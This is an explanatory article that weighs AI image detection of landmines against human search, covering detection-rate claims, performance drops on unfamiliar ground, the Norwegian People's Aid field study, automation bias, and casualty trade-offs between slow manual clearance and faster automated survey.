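A person with a metal detector finds far more buried steel than a drone with a camera does. For buried plastic, the choice of sensor matters more than who operates it, and a person with a metal detector may find less than a radar cart would.

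### Claims of 70, 90 and 95 per cent

Public claims about AI detection usually consist of one percentage, often with no explanation of what it measures. The Straits Times reported in 2026 that the HALO Trust's image-recognition system achieves "around 70 per cent accuracy". That could mean that the system finds 70 per cent of the visible mines (the detection rate, which researchers call recall) or that 70 per cent of its alarms are correct (precision). Precision does not measure how many mines the system misses. "Accuracy" can also mean the share of all image tiles that the software sorts correctly. That measure is nearly worthless here, because if one tile in a hundred contains a mine, software that labels every tile as empty is 99 per cent accurate without finding any mines.

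Scientific American's *Drones and AI Could Locate Land Mines in Ukraine* (2023) reports a detection rate of about 90 per cent for Baur's system. He developed it with Safe Pro, which makes the software that Norwegian People's Aid uses. The magazine does not explain how the rate was measured. The rate may not apply to all 70 types of ordnance on which Baur trained the model, because Columbia University describes a 90 per cent result as being "for only one kind of mine" and not good enough. Baur presented the system as an addition to existing methods, because it does not go over the ground inch by inch. He considered it useful mainly for marking out minefields and locating most of their contents, so that deminers could finish the job more easily.

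Gasser, a sceptic, gives the highest of these figures in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Offer Humanitarian Mine Action?* (2024). He writes that a drone with AI can detect a few types of mine on the surface more than 95 per cent of the time, but he gives no source. He argues that going from there to near-perfect detection of buried, unfamiliar and improvised devices against many kinds of background would be a huge task. He also wants tests to separate sensor failures, software failures and gaps in the training data, since each needs a different remedy.

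Academic papers also report high detection rates. Gallagher and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a robot missed only 1.6 per cent of two types of surface mine. That result may be accurate for the place where the researchers obtained it, but it may not hold elsewhere.

### From Italy to the United States

Lekhak and colleagues tested how a model performs on unfamiliar ground. They used a public collection of 33,771 pictures of inert or replica mines lying on the surface, taken from a ground robot's video. The mines are of two anti-personnel types, the PFM-1 or "butterfly" and the PMA-2 or "starfish". The pictures from Italy show grass and gravel in sun, cloud and shadow. The American ones differ in vegetation, slope, viewing angle and distance, and in the colour and size of the mines.

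The researchers trained 35 versions of nine kinds of model on Italian pictures only, then tested each version on other Italian pictures and on the American ones. Every version did worse on the American pictures, but the size of the drop varied widely.

| Model | Mines found, Italy | Mines found, US | Correct alarms, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 84.7% | 39.7% | 45.9% |
| YOLO26-Small | 81.1% | 18.8% | 59.1% |
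| RF-DETR-Large | 80.5% | 67.5% | 88.3% |
| D-FINE-XLarge | 76.4% | 36.1% | 97.8% |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 75.0% | 59.9% | 78.5% |

YOLOv12-Small found more mines than any other model in Italy, but well under half of the mines in the United States. RF-DETR-Large found slightly fewer in Italy but kept most of its performance in the United States. It is much slower, processing 22 pictures a second against 401 for YOLOv12-Small, but this hardly matters to a survey team that can leave a computer running overnight. Bigger versions of the same model did not reliably keep more of their performance when the location changed.

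Almost all of D-FINE-XLarge's alarms in the American pictures were correct, but it missed nearly two-thirds of the mines. This pattern was particularly misleading because a reviewer who saw only the alarms would have had good reason to trust the model.

The percentages are based on sightings rather than individual mines. The same mine appears in many frames of a video, and a model that misses it in one frame may find it in the next. The share of mines that a model never finds could therefore be smaller than the table suggests. But each extra frame helps less than an independent attempt would, because whatever hides a mine in one frame, such as a shadow or a tuft of grass, usually hides it in the next too.

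The researchers also found that some of the models' apparent failure on an earlier version of the collection came from errors in its labels. The codes for the two mine types were swapped in the American pictures, so correct answers counted as errors. Correcting the codes alone raised the average score of one family of models on those pictures from 10.1 to 35.0 per cent. The original Italian labels captured only 51.1 per cent of the visible mines when measured against the corrected version, though some of the shortfall comes from badly placed boxes. People drew those labels while looking at the pictures, so human inspection of images is not a perfect standard either.

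Even after these corrections, the gap between the two countries remained large. In earlier tests by Baur and others, cited by Lekhak and colleagues, a model for detecting butterfly mines also did worse on unfamiliar scenes, with accuracy of 99.3 per cent when the test scenes were partly familiar and 71.5 per cent when they were entirely new. *MineInsight* (2025) presents another public dataset, with 15 types of mine and 20 harmless objects as distractors, and also predicts difficulties when a model is used in a different season, terrain or weather.

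### Why unfamiliar ground matters

Every minefield differs in some way from the pictures the model was trained on, whether in its soil, crops, weather or the condition of its mines, and armies keep introducing new types of mine. A detection rate measured on familiar scenes is therefore likely to be higher than the rate at the next minefield, by an amount that nobody knows in advance.

The error affects the decision about the land. Suppose again that a strip has a one-in-ten chance of holding a mine, this time a visible one. If surveyors rely on YOLOv12-Small's Italian detection rate, they will think an empty result lowers the chance to 1.7 per cent. At the American rate, the chance is still 6.3 per cent, almost four times as high. These figures treat the percentages in the table as rates per mine, which is only roughly right, but the size of the mistake is clear enough.

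A reviewer notices within an hour if a model starts raising false alarms on a new kind of soil. Missed mines are harder to notice because they leave the map with fewer marks, which is the result everyone hopes to see. To measure the drop in the detection rate, a team would have to plant inert mines in the new area or have people check a sample of the images without the software. Checking images would not reveal mines that the camera failed to capture.

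Adjusting the threshold might recover some of the lost detections. Lekhak and colleagues set each model's threshold on pictures from Italy, at the point that best balanced misses against false alarms. For field use, they recommend choosing a threshold according to the risk, which would normally mean accepting more false alarms to miss fewer mines. They consider image recognition useful for deciding where to inspect more closely, but would not rely on it alone to declare land safe.

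The study covers only two types of mine, one change of country and a robot's view from close to the ground. A drone survey over Ukrainian farmland could do better or worse. The study still shows that a high score in one place is weak evidence of how a model will perform in another, and that the best model in one country may not be the best in the next.

### The field study in Ukraine

The Norwegian People's Aid study is valuable because it draws on real surveys, but it does not measure detection. In its best-known result, which covers the year from March 2024, survey teams used SpotlightAI at 13.4 per cent of the sites they surveyed, and the software played some part in identifying or processing 76.4 per cent of all confirmed hazardous area, measured in square metres.

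Htut warns that the study does not establish causation, so this result does not show that AI made the surveys almost six times as productive. He does not say how teams chose the sites where they used the software, and most sites turn out to contain no hazardous area. If teams used it mainly where they already had signs of mines, or where ordnance lay in the open, those sites would have produced most of the hazardous area even without AI.

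The two percentages may not cover the same work either. Safe Pro, which sells the software, supplied the figures on its use. Clearance teams sometimes ran SpotlightAI again on an area that surveyors had already mapped, so the area could appear twice in its records. Htut suggests this may explain why the area attributed to SpotlightAI in September 2024 was larger than the total hazardous area the charity identified that month. In January and February 2025, when snow grounded the drones, teams used the software on a backlog of old surveys.

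The longer-term totals raise the same doubt. By October 2025 the charity had attributed 5,250 hectares of confirmed hazardous area to sites where SpotlightAI had detected something. Yet it says it identified a little over 5,100 hectares of hazardous area in total in Ukraine between 2022 and 2025, with or without AI. Double counting would explain the difference.

The second part of the study was a trial from 1 August to 8 September 2025 with two survey teams, only one of which had SpotlightAI. Each team received its own randomly assigned villages in the same region and worked for about 325 person-hours. Each identified two confirmed hazardous areas. The team with SpotlightAI mapped 39,072 square metres of hazardous area, or 119.85 per person-hour, and the other team mapped 18,655 square metres, or 57.66 per person-hour.

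Htut treats this as a gain in efficiency but not in speed, because both teams took about the same time per hazardous area. With only two areas per team, one large minefield could produce the entire difference. The team with AI also covered only four villages, while the other team covered eleven. Random assignment makes the teams comparable on average over many villages, but it does little to balance them in a trial this small.

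The study also reports that AI made surveys up to 2.85 times more accurate. It measures accuracy as the share of the assigned land that a team classified as confirmed hazardous area, which was 4.88 per cent for the team with AI and 1.71 per cent for the other. A team would score higher on this measure if its villages happened to contain more mines, or if it drew its boundaries too wide. The measure also fits poorly with the study's own account of good surveying, in which accurate evidence leads to tighter boundaries and less land to clear.

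The time sheets suggest that AI sped up image analysis, a more promising result that the study does not emphasise. The team with AI spent 27 person-hours flying drones, twice as many as the other team, but both spent about 45 person-hours analysing the images. For each hour of flying, analysis took 1.7 hours with the software and 3.3 without it. If this held across more teams and villages, AI would let the same staff examine about twice as many images. The extra flying could also explain why the team with AI mapped more hazardous area.

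Neither part of the study counted the mines that the software missed. Norwegian People's Aid could count them on some of the land by comparing what the software marked with what clearance teams later find when they search the hazardous areas on the ground. Nobody can make that comparison on land that surveyors release without a search.

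## The safety argument for a human check

When an authority releases land without a human search, any mines that the model missed stay in the ground and can kill people who trusted the release. The model's output gives no sign of a miss. The same miss may recur in every field with the same soil or the same type of mine, and nobody may be able to find out why. A trained searcher makes different mistakes and notices clues the model does not use, so a person should check the ground before the public walks on it.

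Several of these steps apply to people as well as to machines, and they support different kinds of check.

### Gasser's editorial

Gasser, an independent consultant, makes the argument most fully in a 2024 editorial. He opens by asking whether readers would walk on land declared safe using an unproven technology, perhaps after only one or two trials. In the late 1990s he investigated why nearly a billion dollars of research funding had produced no matching breakthrough in clearance. More than twenty years ago, enthusiasts promoted airborne sensors and thermal imaging as practical tools, but hardly anyone adopted them. He thinks the promoters of drones and AI are now making the same exaggerated claims.

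Gasser recommends AI for translation, reporting, planning and teaching people about mines, and worries that misusing it for detection will turn the sector against these safer uses. He would accept machine learning in safety-critical work after rigorous trials, with independent experts in both AI and explosives scrutinising the results. He wants the sector to reject it for finding individual mines until research shows it to be effective and reliable "beyond reasonable doubt".

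He also wants AI to meet the same safety criteria as other demining systems, including manual clearance. The two demands may conflict. If nobody has proved manual clearance reliable beyond reasonable doubt, a detector could perform as well as deminers and still fall short of that standard.

One of his arguments relies on a test in which language models gave false but plausible answers, known as hallucinations, between 3 and 16 per cent of the time. This argument is weaker than it looks because the figures come from systems that write text and do not indicate how often an image detector will miss a mine. A detector's closest equivalent to a hallucination is a false alarm, which wastes digging time, but the danger on released land comes from missed mines.

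His point about training data is stronger. Two identical models trained on different pictures are in effect different products. Most developers keep their training data secret, so a national authority cannot tell whether the pictures included the mines in its own fields.

### What has changed since 2024

*AI for Explosive Ordnance Detection in Clearance Operations*, by Kischelewski, Cathcart and colleagues, responded directly to Gasser in 2025. It covers 100 peer-reviewed studies that applied machine learning to real data on explosive ordnance. It concludes that generative AI, the kind that writes text, does not suit the task, so concerns about its risks "will have little relevance" to detection. This answers the concern about hallucination figures but not Gasser's demand for trials. The review also calls for tests under realistic conditions with standardised data, and describes fully automated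 clearance as a distant prospect.

Some of those tests have begun. In May 2024, shortly before Gasser's editorial appeared, the United Nations Development Programme ran a second round of trials of drones and sensors in Ukraine with seven organisations, four of them Ukrainian (Crowther and Shepel, 2024, *Phase II Testing of UAV/Sensor Systems for Humanitarian Mine Action in Ukraine*). Researchers have since published shared collections of test images, including those from the Oklahoma field, which make it easier to compare detectors.

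The international standard on land release also has a new edition, adopted in January 2026, under which remote sensing can do the work of technical survey "when properly trialed", according to UNMAS's *29th International Meeting of Mine Action National Directors and United Nations Advisers* (2026). A member of the drafting group told the meeting that authorities now release land because the evidence meets national criteria, whichever activity produced it. In principle, a drone survey could therefore supply evidence that once required a team on the ground.

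The founder of a Libyan demining organisation, which first piloted drones in 2016, told the same meeting that nobody has resolved whether a drone survey is enough evidence on its own. Another session dealt with AI marketing that hides technical limits, a problem Gasser had complained about two years earlier.

### When people trust the release

A mine can become more dangerous when an authority mistakenly declares the land around it safe. People who suspected the field was mined may have kept their children and tractors out of it, but after the handover they have no reason to. Land release should give people confidence, which UNMAS says they need to feel secure using the land. If a mine remains, people acting on that confidence may set it off.

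This is a good reason to demand a very thorough search, but it does not settle who should do the searching. If a machine would find more mines than a person, having a person search the field does not make the farmer safer. Waiting for a better search can also be dangerous, because people sometimes use suspect land when they have no other.

One reason to prefer people is that they have something to lose. *HMA Global SOPs 2018*, a set of model procedures for demining organisations by the demining specialist Andy Smith, requires supervisors to be ready to walk or drive over land they have declared cleared. This gives them a strong personal reason to be careful, which software lacks. Walking over a field is a weak test of whether it is clear, because a few lines of footprints touch only a tiny part of it. The rule also does not require manual search, since a supervisor could walk over land that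 a machine had searched.

### Misses that nobody notices

A deminer's misses are as hard to notice as a model's. If a metal detector fails to register a mine, the deminer hears nothing and moves on, just as they would over empty ground.

Manual demining has a routine for catching such failures. Under the *HMA Global SOPs 2018*, deminers searching for large buried ordnance test each detector on buried targets before and after each day's work. If a detector fails the later test, they search all the ground it has covered since it last passed again.

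A drone team could adopt the same routine by laying inert mines in the survey area, flying over them at the start and end of the day, and repeating the flight if the software missed one. This would catch a blurred lens or a badly chosen threshold. It would not prove a high detection rate, because a system can pass a small test by luck. One that misses a quarter of all mines would still find all ten planted mines about once in every 18 attempts. To be 95 per cent confident that the true miss rate is under 1 per cent, a team would need about 300 successes in a row, in independent trials and on the same kinds of mine and ground as in the field.

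The deminer's daily test does not prove a high detection rate either. Smith argues that deminers who follow his procedures correctly always have a 100 per cent chance of detecting a specified target, because they are not allowed to use a detector that fails to find it. That is a sensible rule for choosing equipment, but it does not measure how many mines deminers miss while working.

### The same miss in many fields

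A second deminer may catch a mine the first missed because the two differ in skill, habits and concentration, but a second copy of a model is identical to the first and will miss the mine for the same reason.

Suppose 100 fields hold ten mines each. Deminers who miss 5 per cent of the mines at random leave about 50 behind, spread over about 40 fields. Now suppose a model finds every mine except those of one type, which make up 5 per cent of the total and lie in only five fields. It also leaves 50 mines, but those five fields remain as dangerous as if nobody had searched them, and running the model again would not find any more mines.

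Because the model's misses are concentrated in particular types of mine, they are easier to deal with once somebody discovers one. Investigators can identify the type the model cannot find and look for other places where soldiers laid it. When a tired deminer misses a mine, finding it later gives investigators little information about where other missed mines are.

Unfamiliar ground can cause repeated misses, as it did when Lekhak and colleagues tested Italian-trained models on American pictures. Thomas Pingel, who works on detecting butterfly mines from the air, told R&D World that test results often suggest a model will perform at 80 or 90 per cent, "and then you run it and it doesn't". The same article describes a 2018 study of wildlife cameras at 20 locations, in which models recognised animals very well in images from the locations used in training but poorly in images from new ones.

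The training pictures can also contain clues that real minefields lack. Pingel and two colleagues took more than 5,800 photographs of an inert butterfly mine that had a Cyrillic letter on one wing marking it as a training item, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Detecting plastic butterfly landmines from the air*. A model trained on such pictures could learn to rely on the letter and would then do worse on live mines without it. The researchers tested their model on unfamiliar data, which can reveal this kind of weakness.

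The evidence is more encouraging for some other sensors. Kischelewski and colleagues report that neural networks trained on metal-detector data generally kept their performance from one test site to another. This may be because a metal detector's signal depends less on light, season and plant cover than a photograph does.

Deminers can make the same mistake in many fields too. They often share a trainer, a detector model and a required search depth. If a manager gives a whole team detectors that respond only to iron and steel, every deminer will miss plastic mines with too little iron or steel to detect, however carefully they work.

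### Whether anyone can trace the cause

Gasser writes that a machine-learning system would leave no audit trail after a serious error, and no sure way to prevent the error from happening again. His objection covers both what the system did and why, though what it did is much easier to establish.

An operator can store every photograph with its coordinates, the model version, the threshold, and all the scores, including those too low to count as detections. If a farmer later finds a mine, investigators can look up the photograph of that spot. If the mine isn't visible, the sensor or the flight was at fault. If it is visible and scored just below the threshold, a lower threshold would have caught it. If it scored close to zero despite being visible, the training data may have lacked anything similar. The developers can then correct the model and run it on the stored photographs of every other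 field.

Manual search seldom leaves that much evidence. The records show who worked in a lane and with which detector, but usually not what the detector registered over each spot, so a better deminer cannot review the original readings. In this respect a model's errors are easier to investigate than a person's, provided the contract requires the operator to keep the data and share it with the authority.

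The reason for a neural network's error is harder to find, because the network calculates each score from a very large number of internal values, none of which explains the score on its own. Kischelewski and colleagues report that many researchers get equal or better results from simpler models whose outputs are easier to explain. Most of the studies they reviewed used radar or metal-detector data, so this may not hold for drone photographs. People cannot always explain their errors either, since a deminer who missed part of a lane may sincerely believe that he covered all of it.

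Investigators can sometimes prevent a failure from recurring without fully explaining it. If tests show that a model misses one type of mine in long grass, an authority can refuse to accept its results there without knowing why it misses them. But the authority has to discover the pattern first, and may do so only after an accident.

### What a trained searcher notices

A deminer can use evidence that no detector is designed to register. Cut wire, sunken soil or a second mine a metre from the first can suggest where to look next. According to the *HMA Global SOPs 2018*, the most common way to detect an explosive hazard is often to see it, because buried mines are often partly exposed and clearing the undergrowth reveals others.

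An image detector has a narrower task. If its developers trained it to label two types of mine, it has no label for a grenade tied to a tripwire. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes a similar problem in AI models that perform an assigned task but omit safety-critical signals they would otherwise have reported. Developers can give a detector some context. One study that Kischelewski and colleagues reviewed improved detection by teaching a model to recognise simple grids of mines. This would help with a regular minefield but not with mines scattered by an artillery rocket.

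Experts also miss things they are not looking for. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for small lumps in the lungs. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average lump, into the last scan. About 83 per cent of the radiologists did not notice it. A deminer concentrating on the detector's tone could miss a visible wire in the same way.

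Deminers also get tired, which is why the *HMA Global SOPs 2018* allow no more than 40 minutes of work without a ten-minute break. The procedures report that incorrect use of a metal detector contributed to 25 per cent of the accidents in a demining database. The deminer was rarely using the detector when the explosion happened. More often, someone had missed a mine earlier or misjudged where the signal came from. The causes included incomplete coverage of the ground, wrong settings and the wrong kind of detector. Some misses therefore come from the way people use the equipment, but because the figure is a share of accidents, it does not measure how often deminers miss mines.

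All this supports the claim that people and models fail differently. It does not show that people miss fewer mines.

### When the checker trusts the machine

A human check can fail because the person adopts the machine's answer. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount evidence against it. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. When a map has few marks, the second error is the dangerous one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that research in aviation and monitoring has found both errors, though that research concerned older automated systems, not AI. The report adds that the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

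Medical imaging is a close comparison, because radiologists also examine pictures for small and sometimes faint signs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as its clearest evidence. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right, but 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

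Those falls are probably larger than they would be in demining. Correct suggestions raise the first figure and wrong ones lower the second, so the gap between them is larger than the harm from wrong advice alone. The radiologists were also choosing a category for a whole mammogram, whereas a deminer would be searching for something the software had left unmarked.

Other recent experiments also focus on wrong advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), military cadets and members of the public identified aircraft and then saw an AI recommendation. They switched from their own answer to a wrong one from the AI in 9.0 per cent of cases in one group and 3.9 per cent in the other. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) studied a task more like searching for mines in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine radiologists looked for bulging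 arteries in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. But the researchers chose the scans so that half had at least one false alarm, to test the effect of false alarms rather than misses.

There is less evidence about what people do with the unmarked parts of an image. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, found that computer prompts changed how long radiologists looked at a lesion and how much of the lungs their gaze covered. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists could revise their readings after seeing the AI's. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. A surveyor who sees an unmarked map could likewise become more confident without examining the pictures again.

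The strongest counter-evidence comes from the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025). Many of the studies in which it found automation bias used online workers who had no stake in the task. The effect was much weaker in three studies where experts did work like their own, and four others with experts and realistic tasks found none. Deminers are experts, and one who is about to walk across a field has a strong reason to doubt the map, but a reviewer in an office who has to get through thousands of empty pictures by a deadline has less reason to doubt it. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, the existing evidence on time pressure is mixed.

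An organisation can reduce the danger by hiding the machine's results from the second searcher until that person has finished. This takes more work than a quick look at the alarms, since it means doing the search twice.

### What overseeing a search requires

The *HMA Global SOPs 2018* state that "reliable staff must conduct and/or oversee every stage" of search and clearance if people are to be fully confident that land is safe to release. Smith accepts that machines and dogs can help, but he classes the whole process as manual demining, whose quality depends on the professionalism of the staff.

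The words "and/or oversee" could allow a machine to do the searching, but these procedures demand a lot of the people who oversee. Each section leader normally controls eight to ten deminers, and supervisors may come within two metres of them to watch how they work. Supervisors must know the limits of each detector, and inspectors check that the team has covered all the ground. For a drone survey, comparable oversight would include examining the flight coverage, testing the software on planted mines and searching some of the ground it reported empty. Someone who only approves or rejects alarms on a screen oversees a small part of the process.

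Smith emphasizes supervision partly because accident records very often show that field supervision was unsatisfactory. The records are good evidence that deminers need supervision, but weaker evidence that a supervisor will catch a model's errors, because those errors may leave no visible sign in the lane.

### A field with 100 mines

A simple example shows how much the type of check matters. A field holds 100 mines, and an automated system finds 90 of them.

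If people check only the system's alarms, they may save a good deal of digging by rejecting the false ones, but the ten mines the system missed stay in the ground. Reviewing every photograph can find some of them. If four of the ten are visible in the photographs, a perfect reviewer finds those four and leaves six.

Now suppose a team searches all the ground again with a method that finds 99 per cent of mines and fails independently of the first, so that a mine the system missed is no harder than any other for the second method to find. On average, a tenth of a mine remains per field, which means about one such field in ten still holds a mine.

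The two methods may not be independent, however. If five of the ten missed mines contain very little metal, and the second method finds only 80 per cent of that kind, it leaves an average of one low-metal mine and 0.05 of the others. That is 1.05 in total, more than ten times as many as before, and about seven such fields in ten would still hold at least one mine. Both methods could easily miss a small plastic mine under the soil. *The Detection Problem* (Evans, Temple and Nelson, 2024) calls reliable mine detection a stubborn problem for humanitarian teams and armies, eight decades after the Second World War.

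Average detection rates would not show the danger. If those five are the only low-metal mines in the field, the second method finds about 98 per cent of all 100 mines. Someone who knew only the two averages, 90 and 98 per cent, would multiply the miss rates and expect 0.2 mines to remain, less than a fifth of the true average. The automated search would still be worth doing, since the second method alone would leave 1.95 mines. But adding the automated search would reduce that number by less than half, compared with nine-tenths if the methods were independent.

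A human check makes released land safer only if it covers the ground where the machine raised no alarm, and it helps most if its errors are independent of the machine's. A second method can be useful without being completely independent, but it has to find the kinds of mine that the first one misses. Smith's procedures apply the same principle to metal detectors. A detector set up for one depth can miss the same object at another, so some battlefields need two or three searches with different equipment.

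Searching all the ground again loses much of the time the machine saved. Kischelewski and colleagues suggest comparing the images with the predictions of a separate risk model, similar to RELand, as a quicker aid. A team could then send people first to places that the risk model rates as dangerous but where the image model detects nothing.

A team could also use the 99 per cent method to search a random sample, say a tenth, of the ground without alarms. On average, it would find about one of the ten missed mines. Finding even one would be a good reason to search the rest. But if the mines are scattered at random, the team would find nothing about 35 per cent of the time, and all ten would still be in the field.

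## What it costs to keep people in the minefield

Having deminers search the whole field a second time makes released land safer. It also puts them on dangerous ground, keeps farmers waiting and uses money that could clear another field. If these drawbacks are serious enough, requiring a human search could cause more deaths than it prevents.

### Injuries among deminers

The Landmine Monitor recorded 6,929 casualties for 2025, with 1,955 people killed, 4,930 injured and 44 whose fate is unknown, according to The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* (2026). The headline figures don't count deminers separately. Civilians made up 84 per cent of the casualties of known status. The rest were deminers, soldiers and other fighters, about 1,100 people if the same share applied to all casualties. Deminers are probably a small part of that group, since several of the worst-affected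 countries were at war.

The Database of Demining Accidents, an archive of investigation reports compiled by Andy Smith, groups accidents by what the victim was doing, which helps show which ones a machine could prevent. In an excavation accident, a deminer sets off a mine while digging towards a detector signal, so a remote digger or a jet of compressed air would remove the person from danger. Handling accidents happen when someone lifts or disarms an item, and destroying it where it lies avoids that. In a missed-mine accident, someone steps on a mine in ground that a colleague has already searched. Only better detection, by a person or a machine, prevents this.

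Accident reports alone cannot show how risky demining is, because calculating a rate also requires the total hours worked or square metres searched, including on days without accidents. Even then, one organisation's record is weak evidence. If the true risk were one accident a year per 1,000 deminers, an organisation with 1,000 deminers would still have a 37 per cent chance of having no accidents in a given year.

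Olha Kava, a deminer whom Reuters met north of Kyiv, works in a protective vest and visor. These shield the chest and face from a small blast, but the hands stay close to the mine, and a vest offers little protection against an anti-tank mine. Newer procedures keep deminers farther away, for instance by using a machine to pull out tripwires. Kava told Reuters that she is afraid and that fear motivates her to work correctly, according to The Straits Times.

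Deminers in Ukraine also face dangers unrelated to mines. On 24 June 2026, an Iskander missile killed two Norwegian People's Aid staff and injured four others in a village in the Kherson region. The charity then suspended its demining in Ukraine, according to Babel's *Norwegian humanitarian organization suspends demining in Ukraine after death of its employees*. The previous autumn, a ballistic missile killed two deminers from a Danish organisation near Chernihiv, according to Rzeczpospolita's *„Nie rozminujemy Ukrainy nawet w 10 lat”. Dramatyczna skala zagrożenia*. Remote control would not protect an operator at the edge of the same field from such a strike, so machines reduce this danger only if fewer people work within range and for less time.

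### What delay costs

People often use land that may be mined before deminers reach it, and some die. Slower clearance methods prolong that danger. Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, the Monitor co-author who linked Syria's rising casualties to returning civilians, told the Los Angeles Times that the country needs to "radically scale up" its clearance capacity.

In 2003, a UN-backed report estimated that faster mine clearance in Afghanistan could prevent 17,000 deaths or injuries over ten years (UN News, *Afghanistan could be clear of mines in 10 years*, 2003). Afghanistan still recorded almost 500 casualties in 2025, but this does not show that the estimate was wrong, because later fighting added new contamination.

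To weigh delay against missed mines, suppose a district has 20 square kilometres of mined land that causes two civilian casualties a year. Deminers searching by hand would finish in ten years and miss 1 per cent of the mines. An automated system, with nobody checking the ground afterwards, would finish in two years but miss more.

If there are *C* casualties a year at the start and the work takes *T* years at a steady pace, the average field waits *T*/2 years and the delay results in *CT*/2 casualties. That is ten casualties for the manual search and two for the automated one.

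Missed mines then cause casualties on the released land. If a method misses a share *m* of the mines, and people use the land *k* times as much after release, the missed mines cause about *kmC*(*H* − *T*/2) casualties there over a period of *H* years from the start. If *H* is 20 and *k* is 3, the manual search leads to 10.9 civilian casualties in total. The automated search leads to 7.7 if it misses 5 per cent of the mines, but 13.4 if it misses 10 per cent.

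| Use of the land after release | Civilian casualties with manual search | Miss rate at which automated search does equal harm |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 10.3 | 22% |
| Three times as much | 10.9 | 8% |
| Ten times as much | 13.0 | 3% |

A faster method can therefore save lives even if it misses several times as many mines. But the more people trust that released land is safe, the fewer mines the method can miss and still save lives overall. The number of accidents in the district does not affect the break-even rates, since doubling it would double the harm from both delay and missed mines.

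In Lekhak and colleagues' tests, the best of the five image models compared earlier missed about a third of the mine sightings on unfamiliar ground. That is too many under all three assumptions, and a drone camera would also miss buried mines. Delay is a stronger argument for a machine that can find the mines actually in the ground, whatever sensor it uses.

Injuries to deminers change the result only slightly. If the manual search injures one deminer and the automated search injures none, the break-even miss rate in the middle row rises from 7.8 to 8.7 per cent. These injuries are a good reason to protect deminers, but which search is better in this district depends largely on civilian casualties.

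The district could also use both methods. Suppose the machine covers everything in two years and destroys 90 per cent of the mines, while deminers follow at their usual pace and the authority releases only the land they have searched. Casualties then fall to between 2.9 and 3.7, depending on how often deminers miss the same mines as the machine. This assumes that people do not use the half-finished land more than before. If they use it three times as much, the total is about five, still less than half the total under manual search alone. Speed is therefore a stronger reason to send machines in early than to skip the human search. However, using both methods costs more, and farmers still wait up to ten years for an official release.

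The order in which land is cleared also matters. If a fifth of the land causes four-fifths of the casualties, because it lies beside a road or a well, and deminers clear it first, waiting for the manual search causes four casualties instead of ten. The automated search then does equal harm at a miss rate of under 4 per cent, down from about 8. Paul Heslop, the UN adviser, expects a similar order of work in Ukraine. He told Ukrinform, in *UN advisor says Ukraine's demining will take decades*, that removing the most immediate threats to life might take about five years and dealing with most of the problem ten to fifteen.

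To run this comparison for a real district, analysts would need the date and place of each accident and a record of who enters the land and why. They would also need each method's speed, including time lost to moves and breakdowns, and its miss rate for the local mines in the local soil. The change in people's use of the land after release may be hardest to measure, because someone has to observe the same fields before and after. GRIT, a Ukrainian government platform, could supply some of this data. Heslop writes in *The Cost of Doing Nothing, and the Cost of Doing Too Much* that GRIT combines more than thirty layers of data, including minefield records and population movement, and uses AI to rank areas for clearance.

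Each task carries a real chance that a deminer will die or lose a limb, and Heslop also wants the sector to weigh this openly against waiting five years for safer autonomous machines. Whether waiting would reduce casualties depends on who uses the land. If clearing a square kilometre by hand causes 0.05 casualties among deminers, and future machines would cause none, a five-year wait reduces total casualties only where civilian casualties are below 0.01 per square kilometre per year. The imaginary district has ten times that rate. A fenced minefield on an abandoned front line may have almost no civilian casualties, though Heslop warns that it will become much more dangerous once the fence has gone and people have forgotten where the front was.

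### What a square metre costs

The sector depends on a few governments for funding. Five donors provided 62 per cent of the total in 2025, according to The National. Total funding was stable that year, but the Monitor's editors consider future funding less secure. Funding fell for Iraq, Afghanistan and Colombia, while Ukraine received 28 per cent. A US funding freeze in 2025 stalled some programmes and ended others. APP's *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* lists six countries where programmes shut down, including Zimbabwe. Deminers there had destroyed 31,672 anti-personnel mines the year before, more than in any other country, according to the demining charity MAG.

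With a fixed budget, a method that costs twice as much per square metre clears half as much land. Published costs vary widely. The 2003 plan for Afghanistan was to deal with 850 square kilometres for 500 million dollars, or about 59 cents a square metre. A University of Sheffield researcher, writing in The Conversation in 2021, estimated that clearing 5,000 square kilometres worldwide would cost around £14 billion, or £2.80 a square metre. For Ukraine, Rzeczpospolita gives a minimum of about 4,700 zloty a hectare, or 0.47 zloty (roughly 11 euro cents) a square metre. None of these figures separates manual from mechanical work, and the Ukrainian one may include land that needs little searching.

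The cost of manual work depends on how much ground a deminer covers in a day, and estimates differ widely. HALO's figures are 1.9 square metres by hand and 200 with a remote-controlled loader. If these are right, the loader would halve the cost per square metre even if it cost fifty times as much a day as a deminer. Apopo, a Belgian organisation that trains rats to detect mines, says a person clears 100 square metres a day, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Land mines could be almost completely gone within a decade, experts say*. At that speed, the loader saves money only if it costs less than twice as much a day as a deminer.

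Both organisations have a reason to stress how slow manual work is, but metal scrap, roots and hard soil could account for much of the difference. A fair comparison would use the same field and include transport, repairs, fuel, any human search afterwards and damage to the soil. Heslop says flails and tillers, which beat or churn the ground to destroy mines, greatly speed up clearance but also pulverise the soil. In Afghanistan he saw the wind carry loosened topsoil from fertile land down an entire valley.

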